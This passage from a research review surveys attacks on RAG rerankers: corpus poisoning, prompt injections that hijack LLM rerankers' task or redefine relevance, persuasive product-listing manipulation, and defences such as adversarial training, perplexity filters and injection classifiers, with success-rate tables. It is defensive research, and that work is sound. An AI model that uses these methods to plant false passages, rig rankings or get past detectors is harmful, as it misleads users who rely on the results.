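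- **Source text.** Most of a SilentRetrieval passage comes from the best genuine result, so a reranker has good reason to score it highly, as Tamber and Lin's rerankers did with relevant passages that ended in an unrelated sentence.
- **Chunking.** Qian's passages began at around 100 tokens and stayed whole, whereas Nie and colleagues cut their documents into chunks.
- **Fluency.** SilentRetrieval limits perplexity during its search. PoisonedRAG and Joint-GCG produced much less natural text in Qian's own tests.
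- **Cut-off.** Nie and colleagues don't say how many chunks the reranker passed on. A cut-off of one or two would stop many more passages than a cut-off of five.

The choice of reranker probably matters less. Both studies used MonoT5, and more than two thirds of Qian's poisoned passages still reached its top ten. But Qian did not test PoisonedRAG or Joint-GCG with a reranker, so Qian's results can't confirm or refute the large falls that Nie and colleagues found.

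Qian's figures also need some caution. When he planted the edited passage without its false sentence, GPT-4 still judged that 21.3% of the answers endorsed the false claim. Some of these may be errors by the judge or mistakes the system would have made anyway. If every result includes the same 21.3 points, subtracting them shows that the reranker cut the attack's effect from 36.2 points to 25.5, a reduction of 30% instead of 19%. That is still far smaller than the reductions for the static attacks in Nie and colleagues' study.

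### When the attacker plans for the reranker

Qian also tested an adaptive version of his attack that also optimizes passages for a high cross-encoder score. With MiniLM-L6 in place, the top-ten hit rate rose from 73.2% to 79.4%, reversing a little over half of the drop the reranker had caused. Each passage took 42 minutes to produce instead of 15, and its perplexity rose slightly, from 32.4 to 34.8.

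The table compares static and adaptive attacks on Natural Questions. Nie and colleagues' figures are for GPT-4o, and Qian's are for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. In the last two rows, the first stage combines BM25 with a vector retriever. For Qian's adaptive attacks, the "before" figure is the ASR of the static version, since there was no reranker to adapt to.

| Attack | Type | Stages added | ASR before | ASR after | Successes stopped |
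|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Static | Chunking and reranker | 88.2% | 13.3% | 85% |
| The RAG Paradox | Static | Chunking and reranker | 90.2% | 15.1% | 83% |
| Joint-GCG | Static | Chunking and reranker | 94.3% | 32.2% | 66% |
| CRCP | Adaptive | Chunking and reranker | 92.8% | 92.2% | 1% |
| SilentRetrieval | Static | Reranker | 57.5% | 46.8% | 19% |
| SilentRetrieval | Adaptive | Reranker | 57.5% | 51.2% | 11% |
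| SilentRetrieval, hybrid search | Static | Reranker | 52.3% | 41.5% | 21% |
| SilentRetrieval, hybrid search | Adaptive | Reranker | 52.3% | 44.1% | 16% |

In both studies the adaptive attack did better than the static ones, but by very different amounts. Qian's comparison isolates the effect of adaptation better because its static and adaptive attacks are otherwise nearly the same, and there the reranker kept almost half of its benefit against the adaptive attack. CRCP differs from PoisonedRAG and Joint-GCG in how it writes the passage, handles chunks and uses the reranker, so the gap between them doesn't measure adaptation alone.

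SilentRetrieval must also keep most of an existing passage and stay under a fixed perplexity, whereas CRCP can edit a passage written for the attack and has no explicit perplexity limit. An attacker less concerned about detection might therefore do better than Qian's adaptive version. Qian tested that version only on MiniLM-L6, the weakest of his three rerankers, and the attacker used a model from the same family. How well the attack would adapt to a larger or unfamiliar reranker is unknown.

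### Too few accurate passages

A reranker can drop a poisoned passage only if enough other passages score higher. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the top five results for 50 Natural Questions queries in an unpoisoned system, and most queries had fewer than three relevant passages. Suppose a question has two accurate passages and an attacker adds a false one. Even if the reranker puts both accurate passages first, the false one can rank third and reach the language model. With a cut-off of five, the reranker would also have to rank at least three irrelevant passages above the false one to stop it.

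This may explain part of the modest effect in Qian's study. It also means a small company collection, where only one document may answer a given question, could gain less from a reranker than the benchmark results suggest.

Adding correct passages can make poisoning much less successful, even without a reranker. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack success rate of 62% for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. The rate fell to 11% when five correct texts were added for each question, and to 3% with 30. These tests used no reranker, so they don't measure how much one would add. A good reranker might strengthen the effect by ranking the correct texts higher, but one that preferred the poisoned passages could undo it.

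Qian saw a smaller benefit from enlarging the whole collection. Going from 361,000 passages to 21 million lowered SilentRetrieval's top-ten hit rate from 84.6% to 74.2%, roughly as much as adding MiniLM-L6 did. He kept the number of relevant passages per question about the same, so most of the new passages were on other subjects and rarely outranked the poisoned ones.

How many poisoned passages a reranker must stop also depends on the attack. Removing three of PoisonedRAG's five passages might be enough for the accurate ones to determine the answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed CorruptRAG to work with a single passage, which presents the correct answer as outdated to exploit language models' tendency to trust recent information. A reranker that moves this passage from first place to fifth achieves little if the cut-off is five, because the language model still receives the claim that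 the other four passages are out of date.

*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) takes the opposite approach, spreading one false claim across five passages. By default, only about a fifth of each 120-word passage supports the claim, and the rest is ordinary text on the subject. For the Forth Bridge, one passage might blur the difference between the two dates while another mentions 1910 as if it were already established. Pereira and colleagues tested 108 system configurations, sending the retriever's top two, three or five passages straight to the language model. When they sent more passages, several poisoned ones were more likely to appear together and reinforce each other.

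A pointwise reranker would probably do little against an attack that uses several passages to support the same false claim, because it scores each passage alone. Passing fewer passages to the language model would limit how many of the poisoned ones reach it. But this would help an attacker who needs only one passage, provided it ranks near the top, because fewer accurate passages would remain to contradict it.

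## What happens when the reranker is a language model that follows instructions?

Passage E gives the correct opening year of the Forth Bridge and then adds an instruction aimed at a language model. A cross-encoder can only output a score, so it processes the instruction as more text to score. An LLM reranker is trained to follow instructions in its prompt, but the prompt also contains the candidate passages, so an attacker who controls one passage can try to change the reranker's task.

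In tests, most LLM rerankers obey instructions added to a passage, often more than 90% of the time, if the passage is already among the candidates. The attack works much less well in a complete RAG system, partly because the added instruction makes the passage harder to retrieve. Fluent sales arguments that don't instruct the model succeed far more often in the complete system.

### Two ways to take over a ranking

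The system's instructions, the user's query and the candidate passages reach an LLM reranker as one sequence of tokens. The prompt usually labels each passage, but the labels are tokens too, and nothing prevents the model from obeying a sentence inside a passage. Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, attribute the weakness to two failures. The model may not separate the passages from its instructions, and when two instructions conflict, it may not give priority to the system's. (The first author is Yaoyao Qian, not the Jiachen Qian who wrote *SilentRetrieval*.)

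They describe two kinds of injection:

- **Replacing the task.** The added text tells the model to stop judging relevance and do something simpler that always leads to the attacker's passage. The attacker needs to know roughly what output the system expects, such as a single letter. Qian and colleagues call this decision objective hijacking.
- **Redefining relevance.** The model goes on ranking by relevance, but the added text gives "relevant" a new meaning that only the attacker's passage satisfies. This works with any output format. Their name for it is decision criteria hijacking.

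If passage E used the second kind, the reranker would still return the passage it rated most relevant to the bridge, but that would be E however good passage A was. Neither kind has to mention the query, so an attacker could add the same text to every page of a site. Neither requires access to the model's parameters or trial and error.

### How often the injections work

In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (February 2026), Yin, Wang and colleagues repeated these experiments with more models. They ran 4,096 instances, built from the TREC queries of 2019 or 2020, for each combination of model, ranking format, attack and dataset. Each instance held two passages in the pairwise format and four in the setwise and listwise formats.

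The researchers first ran each instance without an attack. They then added the injection to a passage that the model had not put first and ran the instance again. The attack succeeded if the model now put that passage first. A model that ignored the injection would have an attack success rate close to 0%.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, on the 2019 queries with the injection at the end of the passage.

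| Model | Pairwise, task replaced | Pairwise, relevance redefined | Setwise, task replaced | Setwise, relevance redefined | Listwise, relevance redefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6 | 3.3 | 73.0 | 70.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7 | 8.0 | 87.2 | 83.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9 | 95.4 | 90.0 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1 | 70.9 | 94.9 | 90.5 | 99.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
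| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4.4 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 5.3 | No valid output |

The table omits task replacement in the listwise format because Yin and colleagues found an error in the original attack text and excluded the corrected version from their later comparisons. They also left out pointwise reranking because both attacks target a choice between passages.

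Attacks on Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini succeeded almost every time in the setwise format. The gap between an ASR of 90% and one of 99.8% widens over a full ranking, because a reranker sorting 100 candidates makes many comparisons. In a simple knockout with groups of four, a passage would have to win four rounds to come first. If the rounds were independent, an ASR of 99.8% per round would put the attacker's passage first 99% of the time, compared with 66% of the time at 90% and almost never at 5%.

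### Are larger models more vulnerable?

Both teams conclude that larger models are generally easier to hijack. A likely reason is that the attack depends on the model carrying out an instruction accurately, which larger models do better. The results for Qwen3-1.7B fit this explanation. It nearly always switched to a simpler task when told to, but in the pairwise format it hardly ever applied the new definition of relevance. Applying that definition required it to keep the original task and change one part.

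The trend is uneven, however. In the Gemma-3 family, the attack success rate rose fairly steadily with size. In the Qwen3 family, attacks that redefined relevance succeeded in 75.3% of pairwise instances against the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, but in 3.3% against the model almost three times its size.

In a small test by Qian and colleagues, by contrast, injection had less effect on the larger model. They had two Llama-3 models rank the top ten Google results for each of ten everyday searches, then added an injection to the page that the model had ranked last. Averaged over eleven versions of the ranking prompt, the page rose 3.5 places with the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.5 with the 70-billion-parameter one.

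Ten searches are too few to overturn the main finding. The published averages for the larger model are also all multiples of one eighth, which suggests they cover only eight of the ten searches. But the test shows that an injection's effect can be modest on a full web page, even though similar text works almost every time on short passages.

Document length may be part of the explanation. When Yin and colleagues tested other collections, attacks succeeded most often on DBpedia entries (about 50 words on average), less often on TREC-COVID's biomedical abstracts (161 words), and less often still on Touché-2020's arguments (292 words). An injection of fixed length makes up a smaller share of a longer text and may influence the model less. RAG systems that cut documents into short chunks would lose that protection. SciFact doesn't fit the pattern, because attacks succeeded less often there than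 on Touché-2020 even though its documents are shorter.

### When every irrelevant passage carries an injection

Yin and colleagues also measured the damage to a full ranking. BM25 supplied 100 candidates per query, and each model reranked them in the setwise format. In the worst condition, with the task replaced and the injection at the end, Llama-3.3-70B's nDCG@10 fell from 0.729 to 0.074. BM25 alone scored 0.506, so using the attacked reranker was much worse than using none. Across all fifteen models and every version of the attack, average nDCG@10 fell from 0.658 to 0.295.

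These figures come from an extreme case in which every candidate that assessors had judged irrelevant contained an injection and none of the relevant ones did. An attacker would have to control all those pages and know which ones were irrelevant. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely in practice.

A single injected passage would lower nDCG@10 much less. In the Forth Bridge example, putting the stuffed passage first lowered it only from 1 to 0.74. An operator might see such a drop as a modest loss of quality, even though the attacker would have fully succeeded. The ASR on a single passage is therefore the better measure for a realistic attack.

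Fourteen of the fifteen models lost more ranking quality when the injection came at the end of a passage than when it came at the start, and the average gap was 0.11. Against Tamber and Lin's cross-encoders, by contrast, inserted queries mostly worked best at the start. A filter that checks only the opening of each passage would suit those cross-encoders but miss injections at the end, which did more damage to nearly all the language models.

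### Why did Flan-T5 resist?

Flan-T5 was the clear exception. Its average attack success rate across the pairwise and setwise formats was 3.2% for the 0.8-billion-parameter version and 3.3% for the 3-billion-parameter version. Qwen3 models of roughly similar size averaged 50.0% and 43.5%, though those averages also include the listwise format. When every irrelevant passage carried an injection, the larger Flan-T5 scored between 0.691 and 0.714, compared with 0.695 without an attack.

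The small improvements probably arose because only irrelevant passages carried the added text, which may have made them look even less relevant.

Flan-T5 is an encoder–decoder model. Its encoder processes the whole prompt, letting each token draw on the tokens before and after it, and its decoder generates the answer. The other models in the study are decoder-only, so each token draws only on earlier ones. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways the encoder–decoder design might help, but they tested neither.

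They first suggest that decoder-only models give too much weight to the end of the prompt, and that an encoder avoids this. The results only weakly support this explanation. Qwen3-0.6B switched tasks in 99.8% of pairwise instances even when the injection was at the start of the passage, and Flan-T5, which has an encoder, was still more vulnerable to injections at the end.

Yin and colleagues' second suggestion is that T5 models may learn to notice material that doesn't belong because their pre-training has them fill in missing stretches of text. But MonoT5 is also a T5 model, and Parry and colleagues moved passages up its ranking by dozens of places by adding a few out-of-place words. T5 models are evidently not robust to inserted text in general.

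Flan-T5 may just be worse at following unusual instructions, since it could not produce a ranked list in the required format even without an attack. Gemma-3-1B, a decoder-only model, also had a low average ASR of 8.3%, but it ranked so badly (nDCG@10 of 0.233) that its resistance is more likely due to incompetence than good design. Flan-T5, however, ranked almost as well as models ten times its size. A model that judges relevance well and ignores most other requests would make a good reranker, whatever its architecture.

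Giving an encoder–decoder model and a decoder-only model the same instruction training would help separate these explanations. Attacking Flan-T5 with text designed for it would also be worthwhile, because the study used fixed injections that Qian and colleagues had developed on decoder-only models.

### Getting as far as the reranker

All these tests begin with the attacker's passage already in the reranker's prompt. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, the same team (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the earlier stages in May, using Amazon's product listings. A retriever selected ten products for each query, a listwise reranker ordered them, and the top five went to a language model that recommended three. Qwen3-8B did both the reranking and the recommending.

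They ran 200 queries with BM25 and 200 with a vector retriever. In the main test they attacked the product that the system had ranked tenth before any attack, and they counted a success if its title appeared among the three recommendations. They compared seven attacks of three types:

- **Injected instructions.** They added Qian and colleagues' redefinition of relevance to the end of the listing.
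- **Text written by a language model.** CORE-review adds an invented customer testimonial, and CORE-reason adds a mock analysis that concludes in the product's favour. TAP tries many promotional messages, some of them phrased as orders, and keeps improving the most effective ones.
- **Gradient-based text.** STS, SRP and RAF choose the added words using a model's gradients. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, designed RAF to keep the words fluent as well.

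Earlier studies of such attacks edited a listing inside a fixed set of products, so the language model always received it. Yin and colleagues call this a frozen context. In the end-to-end protocol, researchers edit the listing in the collection, rebuild the search index and run every stage again, so the added text can make the product drop out of the ten candidates.

### The reranker can help the attacker

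Yin and colleagues first kept retrieval frozen and added only the reranker. This raised the success rate by 16.5 percentage points on average, compared with giving the same ten products directly to the recommending model. Passing on only the top five then lowered the rate by 4.6 points.

The reranker helped attackers because it moved the attacked product up from tenth place, and the recommending model favours products near the top of its list. The injected instructions and the three attacks written by a language model gained 25.5 points on average, while the gradient-based attacks gained only 4.5.

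The starting position probably exaggerates this effect. A product in tenth place has the most to gain from reranking, and injections also work best on this reranker when they come late in its input. Moving the same listings with injected instructions from sixth to tenth place raised the share that reached the reranker's top three from 31% to 66%. Without a reranker, the same move lowered the share that the language model recommended from 13% to 11%.

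With the cut-off, TAP lost 17 points because the reranker often left its products between sixth and tenth place. Injected instructions lost only half a point.

### Results for the whole pipeline

The end-to-end results look very different. The table gives the percentage of attacked products that passed each stage, averaged over the two retrievers. The last column is the success rate with a frozen context, a reranker and a cut-off of five.

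| Attack | Retrieved | Passed the cut-off | Recommended | Recommended, frozen context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 59.3 | 20.5 | 14.8 | 43.5 |
| CORE-review | 92.3 | 61.3 | 46.8 | 55.0 |
| CORE-reason | 94.8 | 67.5 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| TAP | 88.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 | 56.8 |
| SRP | 76.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| RAF | 76.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| STS | 71.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

About a fifth of the attacked products dropped out at retrieval, although all had been among the ten candidates before the attack. Products with injected instructions dropped out most often, because the instructions added text unrelated to the query and so lowered the listing's match with it. CORE-reason lost the fewest products. Its text repeats the query several times, which raises a listing's retrieval score, and it was the only one of the stronger attacks to do better end to end than with a frozen context.

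The reranker then placed 71% of the retrieved products with CORE-reason's text above the cut-off, compared with 35% of those with injected instructions and about 5% of those altered by gradient-based attacks. Without an attack, none of them would have passed, because the system had ranked each one tenth.

Retrieval losses explain only part of the poor result for injected instructions. With a frozen context, 69% of the products containing these instructions passed the cut-off. If the same share of retrieved products had passed in the end-to-end test, 41% of all attacked products would have reached the language model, but only 20.5% did.

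The listing's position probably explains much of the difference. The frozen protocol kept the listing tenth in the reranker's input, where injections work best, while the end-to-end protocol put it wherever the retriever ranked it. The frozen protocol therefore overstated the attack's success in two ways.

Injected instructions can still be harmful despite these low rates, because an attacker is much more likely to succeed with a page that already ranks fairly well. When the target was the product in sixth place, just below the cut-off, the success rate for injected instructions doubled to 29%, and CORE-reason's rose to 69.5%.

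An attacker can also design malicious text to be retrieved. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues) reports retrieval rates near 100% for malicious text that includes a fragment written to match the query. Yin and colleagues' injected instructions had no such fragment, so their 41% loss at retrieval may not hold against an attacker who adds one.

All these figures come from one language model and one product catalogue. The system also ranked products by their text alone, whereas a real shop can use sales records and verified ratings, which an attacker can't change by editing a listing.

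### Optimised text and the limits of transfer

The gradient-based attacks looked stronger in earlier work. Xing and colleagues tested RAF on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models ranked books, cameras or coffee machines listed in random order. The researchers estimated that a product would have an average rank of 5.5 without an attack. Adding about 30 tokens improved the average to between 2.4 and 5.3, depending on the model and category.

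RAF builds its text one token at a time. It first uses gradients to shortlist tokens that should raise the product's rank and read naturally, then measures both effects exactly for each one. This second step gives more weight to fluency where the model assigns high probability to only a few next words, and more to rank where many words would fit. The text had a perplexity of 11 to 29, usually far below that of STS or SRP, so a filter for garbled language would probably miss much of it.

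Attackers can't access the gradients of commercial models, so they have to optimise the text on another model. RAF text optimised on Llama-3.1-8B worked about as well on the other three open models. On GPT-5.1, however, the average rank was 5.76, which is no better than Xing and colleagues' estimate for products with no added text. They describe the result as partial effectiveness because SRP did slightly worse, at 5.95.

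The gradient-based attacks failed even though Yin and colleagues optimised them on Qwen3-8B, the model under attack. The researchers attribute this to the attacks targeting the recommending model and not the reranker. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attacks also did poorly when the listings skipped the reranker and went directly to the recommending model. It recommended RAF's products in only 2% of cases from tenth place, and in 13% or less from sixth. The attacks may depend heavily on the exact prompt used during optimisation, which an outsider would rarely know.

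### A guard trained on the same attacks

Yin and colleagues tested three existing classifiers that could remove manipulated listings before they reach the language model. Prompt Guard, a small detector from Meta, did best on injected instructions, with an F1 score of 95.6%. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. But Prompt Guard scored at most 0.5% on CORE-review, CORE-reason and TAP, the three attacks that worked best end to end. A detector of injected instructions is poorly suited to CORE because CORE's text doesn't contain any.

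They then trained Prompt Guard further on attacked and clean listings from 104 queries. The paper's introduction reports an F1 of 97.3%. Its detailed results show an average F1 of 96.9% when half of the listings contain an attack and 81.2% when about one in ten does.

In the second, more realistic test, about 29% of the listings that the guard flagged were clean. Together, these figures imply that it flagged roughly 4% of all clean listings. At that rate, in a shop with no attackers and ten candidates per search, the guard would flag about four genuine products in every ten searches.

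The guard was trained and tested on the same seven attacks, with only the queries changed. CORE's examples follow a template with recurring headings, so the guard may have learned to recognise the template. Leaving one attack out of the training data would show whether the guard can detect unfamiliar manipulation. A harder test, which the guard did not face, would be an adaptive attack, where the attacker rewrites a listing until it passes. Yin and colleagues conclude that current attacks are easy to detect, but their results support this only for attackers who don't change their methods.

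In *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a language model scores each listing for five persuasive devices, including claims of authority, false urgency and attacks on named competitors. The system demotes listings that use any of them forcefully. It caught 89.6% of the CORE-reason attacks and 96.2% of the CORE-review attacks, and flagged 1.2% of honest texts.

These averages combine very different results for shopping and general web search. On Amazon listings, the method caught at least 97.5% of each type of attack, but on MS MARCO passages it caught only 50.0% of the CORE-reason attacks and 77.1% of the CORE-review attacks. Yu and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know about the defence. An attacker who did could write in a plainer style to avoid detection, though the text might then influence the reranker less.

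### Newer models and rerankers that reason

The models in the February study all date from 2025 or earlier, and developers may since have made their models better at ignoring instructions in documents. The closest test on a newer model is in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, where Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) attacked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. These models read a fixed set of web pages and produced a ranked list of recommendations, a task similar to listwise reranking, although there was no separate reranker.

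In each trial, another language model had up to 20 attempts at editing one page. It used one of 23 techniques and received the resulting ranking after each attempt. The chosen business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. The successful edits worked again about 80% of the time when the researchers repeated them in fresh sessions.

In Caville and colleagues' tests, plain claims that a business ranked first, and ready-made lists with it at the top, generally worked better than instructions to the model, though how much better depended on the model. This agrees with end-to-end results for product search, where CORE's sales arguments held up better than injected instructions. Caville and colleagues tested only pages that had already reached the model, so their success rate doesn't account for pages that retrieval would have missed.

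Some recent rerankers write out a chain of reasoning before they order the passages. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes three ways to build them: prompting an existing model to reason, training it on examples of reasoning, or using reinforcement learning. An October 2026 search of preprints found no test of injections on such a reranker.

Reasoning could make a reranker more or less robust. A model that examines each passage step by step has more chance to notice that one contains instructions. But CORE-reason succeeds by supplying an argument for its product, and a reranker that reasons at length might accept that argument. Researchers could start to test this by running the 4,096 instances from the February experiment on one model with reasoning on and then off.

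## Can rerankers be trained or instrumented to resist manipulation?

Training can remove some of the weaknesses described so far. Training a reranker on passages with inserted queries almost eliminates the advantage those queries give, without making its ordinary rankings worse. Other defences use signals besides the relevance score, such as how unusual a passage's wording is, what happens inside the model as it processes the passage, or how the candidates compare with one another. Most of these defences work well against the attacks in their own tests. There is much less evidence that any of them would stop a fluent false answer such as passage D, especially if its author knows the defence.

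### Training on manipulated passages

Adversarial training adds manipulated passages to the training data. Tamber and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-0.6B, the small reranker whose results without such training appeared earlier. For each training passage *d* they made an altered version *d̃*, scored both, and added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$w\cdot\max\big(0,\; s(q,\tilde d)-s(q,d)\big)^2$$

The weight *w* sets how much the penalty counts. If the original scores 4.0 and the altered version 4.5, the penalty is 0.25*w*. If the altered version scores 3.9, there is no penalty. For inserted queries, the model instead received a penalty when an irrelevant passage containing the query scored higher than the relevant passage.

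They trained separate rerankers on five kinds of change:

- **Typos and word edits**, such as swapped letters and repeated or deleted words.
- **Gradient-guided swaps**, in which the model's own gradients suggest the replacement words.
- **Shifted vectors**, small changes to the numbers that represent each token, in the direction that raises the loss most.
- **Insertions** of unrelated sentences or of the query.
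- **Paraphrases**, which the model learned to score like the original.

Another reranker combined all of these except paraphrases. To test the rerankers, a program edited each irrelevant passage until it ranked first, for up to 512 steps, trying 256 versions at each step. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) as a percentage. For the edit attacks, this is followed by the average number of steps, counting a failed attack as 512. The last column is nDCG@10 on a scale of 100, averaged over several collections.

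| Training | Typos and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible-word swaps | Unrelated sentence | Inserted query | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 / 122 | 97.9 / 62 | 93.8 / 88 | 21.1 | 3.08 | 61.5 |
| Typos and word edits | 75.6 / 270 | 95.2 / 106 | 90.7 / 115 | 23.0 | 3.05 | 62.1 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2 / 202 | 88.3 / 178 | 91.4 / 111 | 21.8 | 2.96 | 61.5 |
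| Shifted vectors | 91.1 / 168 | 97.6 / 76 | 94.9 / 91 | 20.1 | 3.29 | 62.2 |
| Insertions | 96.2 / 112 | 100 / 52 | 95.9 / 83 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 61.9 |
| Paraphrases | 95.9 / 114 | 98.3 / 55 | 94.5 / 88 | 21.1 | 2.57 | 62.3 |
| Combined | 80.8 / 273 | 94.5 / 151 | 92.4 / 116 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 62.4 |

Training on insertions cut the success of both insertion attacks by about 99%. Edit attacks still succeeded at least three quarters of the time, but they took more steps. Against the combined reranker, typos and word edits took 273 steps instead of 122, which meant scoring about 70,000 versions of a passage instead of 31,000. That could deter an attacker who has to submit every version to a live system, but an attacker with a copy of the reranker would only need more computing time.

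None of the rerankers was trained on plausible-word swaps, in which a language model suggests replacements that fit the context, so the column for these swaps measures resistance to an unfamiliar attack. Training on typos and word edits helped somewhat against them, raising the average from 88 steps to 115. But it did not help against inserted unrelated sentences, and training on insertions made the reranker slightly easier to beat with edits. Resistance therefore carried over between kinds of edit but not between edits and insertions. This may be particular to rerankers, because insertion training improved resistance to edits in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers.

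Training at this strength never reduced ranking quality, and the combined reranker scored 0.9 points higher than the untrained one. The extra computation happens during training, so searches take no longer than before.

The near-zero figure for unrelated sentences can understate the risk, because Tamber and colleagues count a success only if the sentence raises the passage's score. Passage C could score slightly lower with its hotel advertisement and still rank above the cut-off, and the hotel would still get exposure.

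The team also tested resistance only on MS MARCO passages, which were part of the training data. The test sentences came from the same two sources as the training sentences. The content-injection classifiers described earlier missed far more when the inserted sentences were of an unfamiliar kind, and this reranker could likewise be less resistant to them. None of the training examples taught the reranker to prefer a true passage to a false one.

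### A guarantee that covers only synonyms

Wu, Zhang and colleagues, who developed the synonym attack PRADA, also published a defence, CertDR, in 2022. It offers a mathematical guarantee, or certificate, that no permitted set of synonym swaps can lift a given document from below rank *K* into the top *K*.

The method makes many copies of a document, randomly swapping words for synonyms from fixed lists, and uses the copies' mean score as the document's score. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the random copies of the altered document largely overlap with those of the original, so the mean can't change much.

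A simplified calculation shows how this produces a guarantee. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1, and that a word and its replacement share 90% of their random substitutes. Replacing one word can then change a document's average score by at most 0.1, and replacing *R* words can change it by at most 1 − 0.9^*R*. If the fifth-ranked document averages 0.80 and the twentieth averages 0.55, replacing two words in the twentieth can raise its average to at most 0.74, so it can't reach the top five. Replacing five words could in principle add 0.41, which is more than the gap between the two documents, so the guarantee no longer holds.

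The certificate does not cover attacks that add text, such as keyword stuffing, inserted queries, unrelated sentences and prompt injections. It also doesn't cover false passages written from scratch, synonyms missing from the lists, or documents that already rank in the top *K*. Even in the cases it covers, the guarantee holds only with high probability because the average comes from a finite sample, and each document needs many runs of the model.

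Averaging also doesn't protect against a changed date. If the lists treated 1890 and 1910 as interchangeable, CertDR would guarantee that swapping one for the other barely affected the score, which would help the author of passage D.

### Filtering out improbable text

A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable. For a passage of *T* tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

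If a language model gives every token in a passage a probability of 1/30, the passage's perplexity is 30. Gibberish built with gradients often has a perplexity in the hundreds, so a filter can catch it by rejecting passages above a fixed threshold.

Language models choose words that are probable in context, so their text usually has low perplexity. CRAFT's altered passages had slightly lower perplexity than the originals, so a perplexity limit strict enough to catch most of them would probably reject most of the originals too.

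In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested a perplexity filter that used GPT-2, an older language model. They set the threshold to reject about 1% of clean passages, then ran the filter on the passages released with PoisonedRAG for Natural Questions. It rejected 0.5% of the clean passages and none of the poisoned ones. Jiachen Qian's PoisonedRAG passages had a perplexity high enough for a filter to catch easily, so he probably used a different version of the attack.

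The poisoned passages tended to have higher perplexity than the clean ones (AUC 0.77), but the difference was too small to be useful. Even when the threshold was loosened to allow the rejection of 5% of clean passages, the filter missed 81% of the poisoned ones. On medical text, it missed only 6% and rejected no clean passages, but Kumar and Sahaym had generated the poisoned medical passages from templates, and the wording was evidently less natural. Testing on that collection alone would have made the filter look excellent.

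### Signals inside the reranker

A cross-encoder computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, before its last layer reduces them to one score. These activations may contain signs of manipulation that the score does not show. In *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on them using multi-instance learning, which learns from labels that apply to a whole group, such as "at least one of these five chunks is poisoned". Their system, CEG-RAG, predicts whether a retrieved set contains poisoned chunks and which ones they are. It then replaces the suspicious ones so that the language model still receives the same number of chunks.

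On MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, CEG-RAG detected over 85% of the poisoned sets and reduced the attack success rate by an average of 88.7%. According to the paper's summary, results held across different rerankers. The summary describes the false-positive rate only as "very low", but the exact rate matters because real attacks are presumably rare. If one query in 1,000 is under attack and the system detects 85% of attacks, about 92% of its alarms will be false if it also flags 1% of clean sets, compared with about 11% if it flags 0.01%.

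The summary also doesn't mention any attacker who knew about the classifier, and two other studies suggest that such knowledge could make a large difference. *Through the Stealth Lens* looks for poison in the attention weights of the language model that writes the answer, since a planted passage often receives an unusual amount of attention. Attacks designed to hide this pattern succeeded up to 35% of the time. Kumar and Sahaym's survey reports false-alarm rates of 5% to 45% for the filter.

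Kumar and Sahaym also attacked a detector they had built. Their attacker changed a fact in a genuine passage, then swapped words until the detector accepted it, making up to 500 attempts per document. The detector accepted 97.7% of these documents. The detector used features of the text and the retrieved set, not a reranker's activations, so CEG-RAG might do better, but only a similar test could show that.

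Activations also depend on the same input as the score, so they can't separate passage D from an identically worded honest passage.

### Detecting the attack or the pasted question

Many tests of RAG defences use PoisonedRAG, whose passages open with the target question. Genuine passages rarely contain the user's exact question, so a defence can catch the attack without detecting false or harmful content. In Kumar and Sahaym's test on Natural Questions, a crude detector that looked for the question caught every poisoned passage and flagged only 2.5% of the clean ones.

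They then deleted the pasted question and left the rest unchanged. The retriever still found 93% of the passages, but the crude detector missed 88%. RAGuard, a published filter that checks perplexity and similarity to the query, missed 76%, up from 19%.

Of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, at least eight used poisoned passages that contained the question. High detection rates in those evaluations may show only that the defence can detect a pasted question, which an attacker can easily leave out. Twelve of the 21 did not report how many clean passages the defence rejected at the setting it used.

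### Testing how stable a match is

A passage built with gradients may match a query because of a few carefully chosen tokens. If so, hiding some of them at random should disrupt the match. A genuine passage should be less affected because it has many relevant words. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) uses this idea to rerank the results of a vector retriever without training another model.

For each passage, ProGRank makes 20 runs with random tokens hidden and random parts of the encoder switched off. In each run it computes a gradient *g*, which describes how the similarity score would respond to small changes in one layer of the retriever. It then measures how well the gradients agree:

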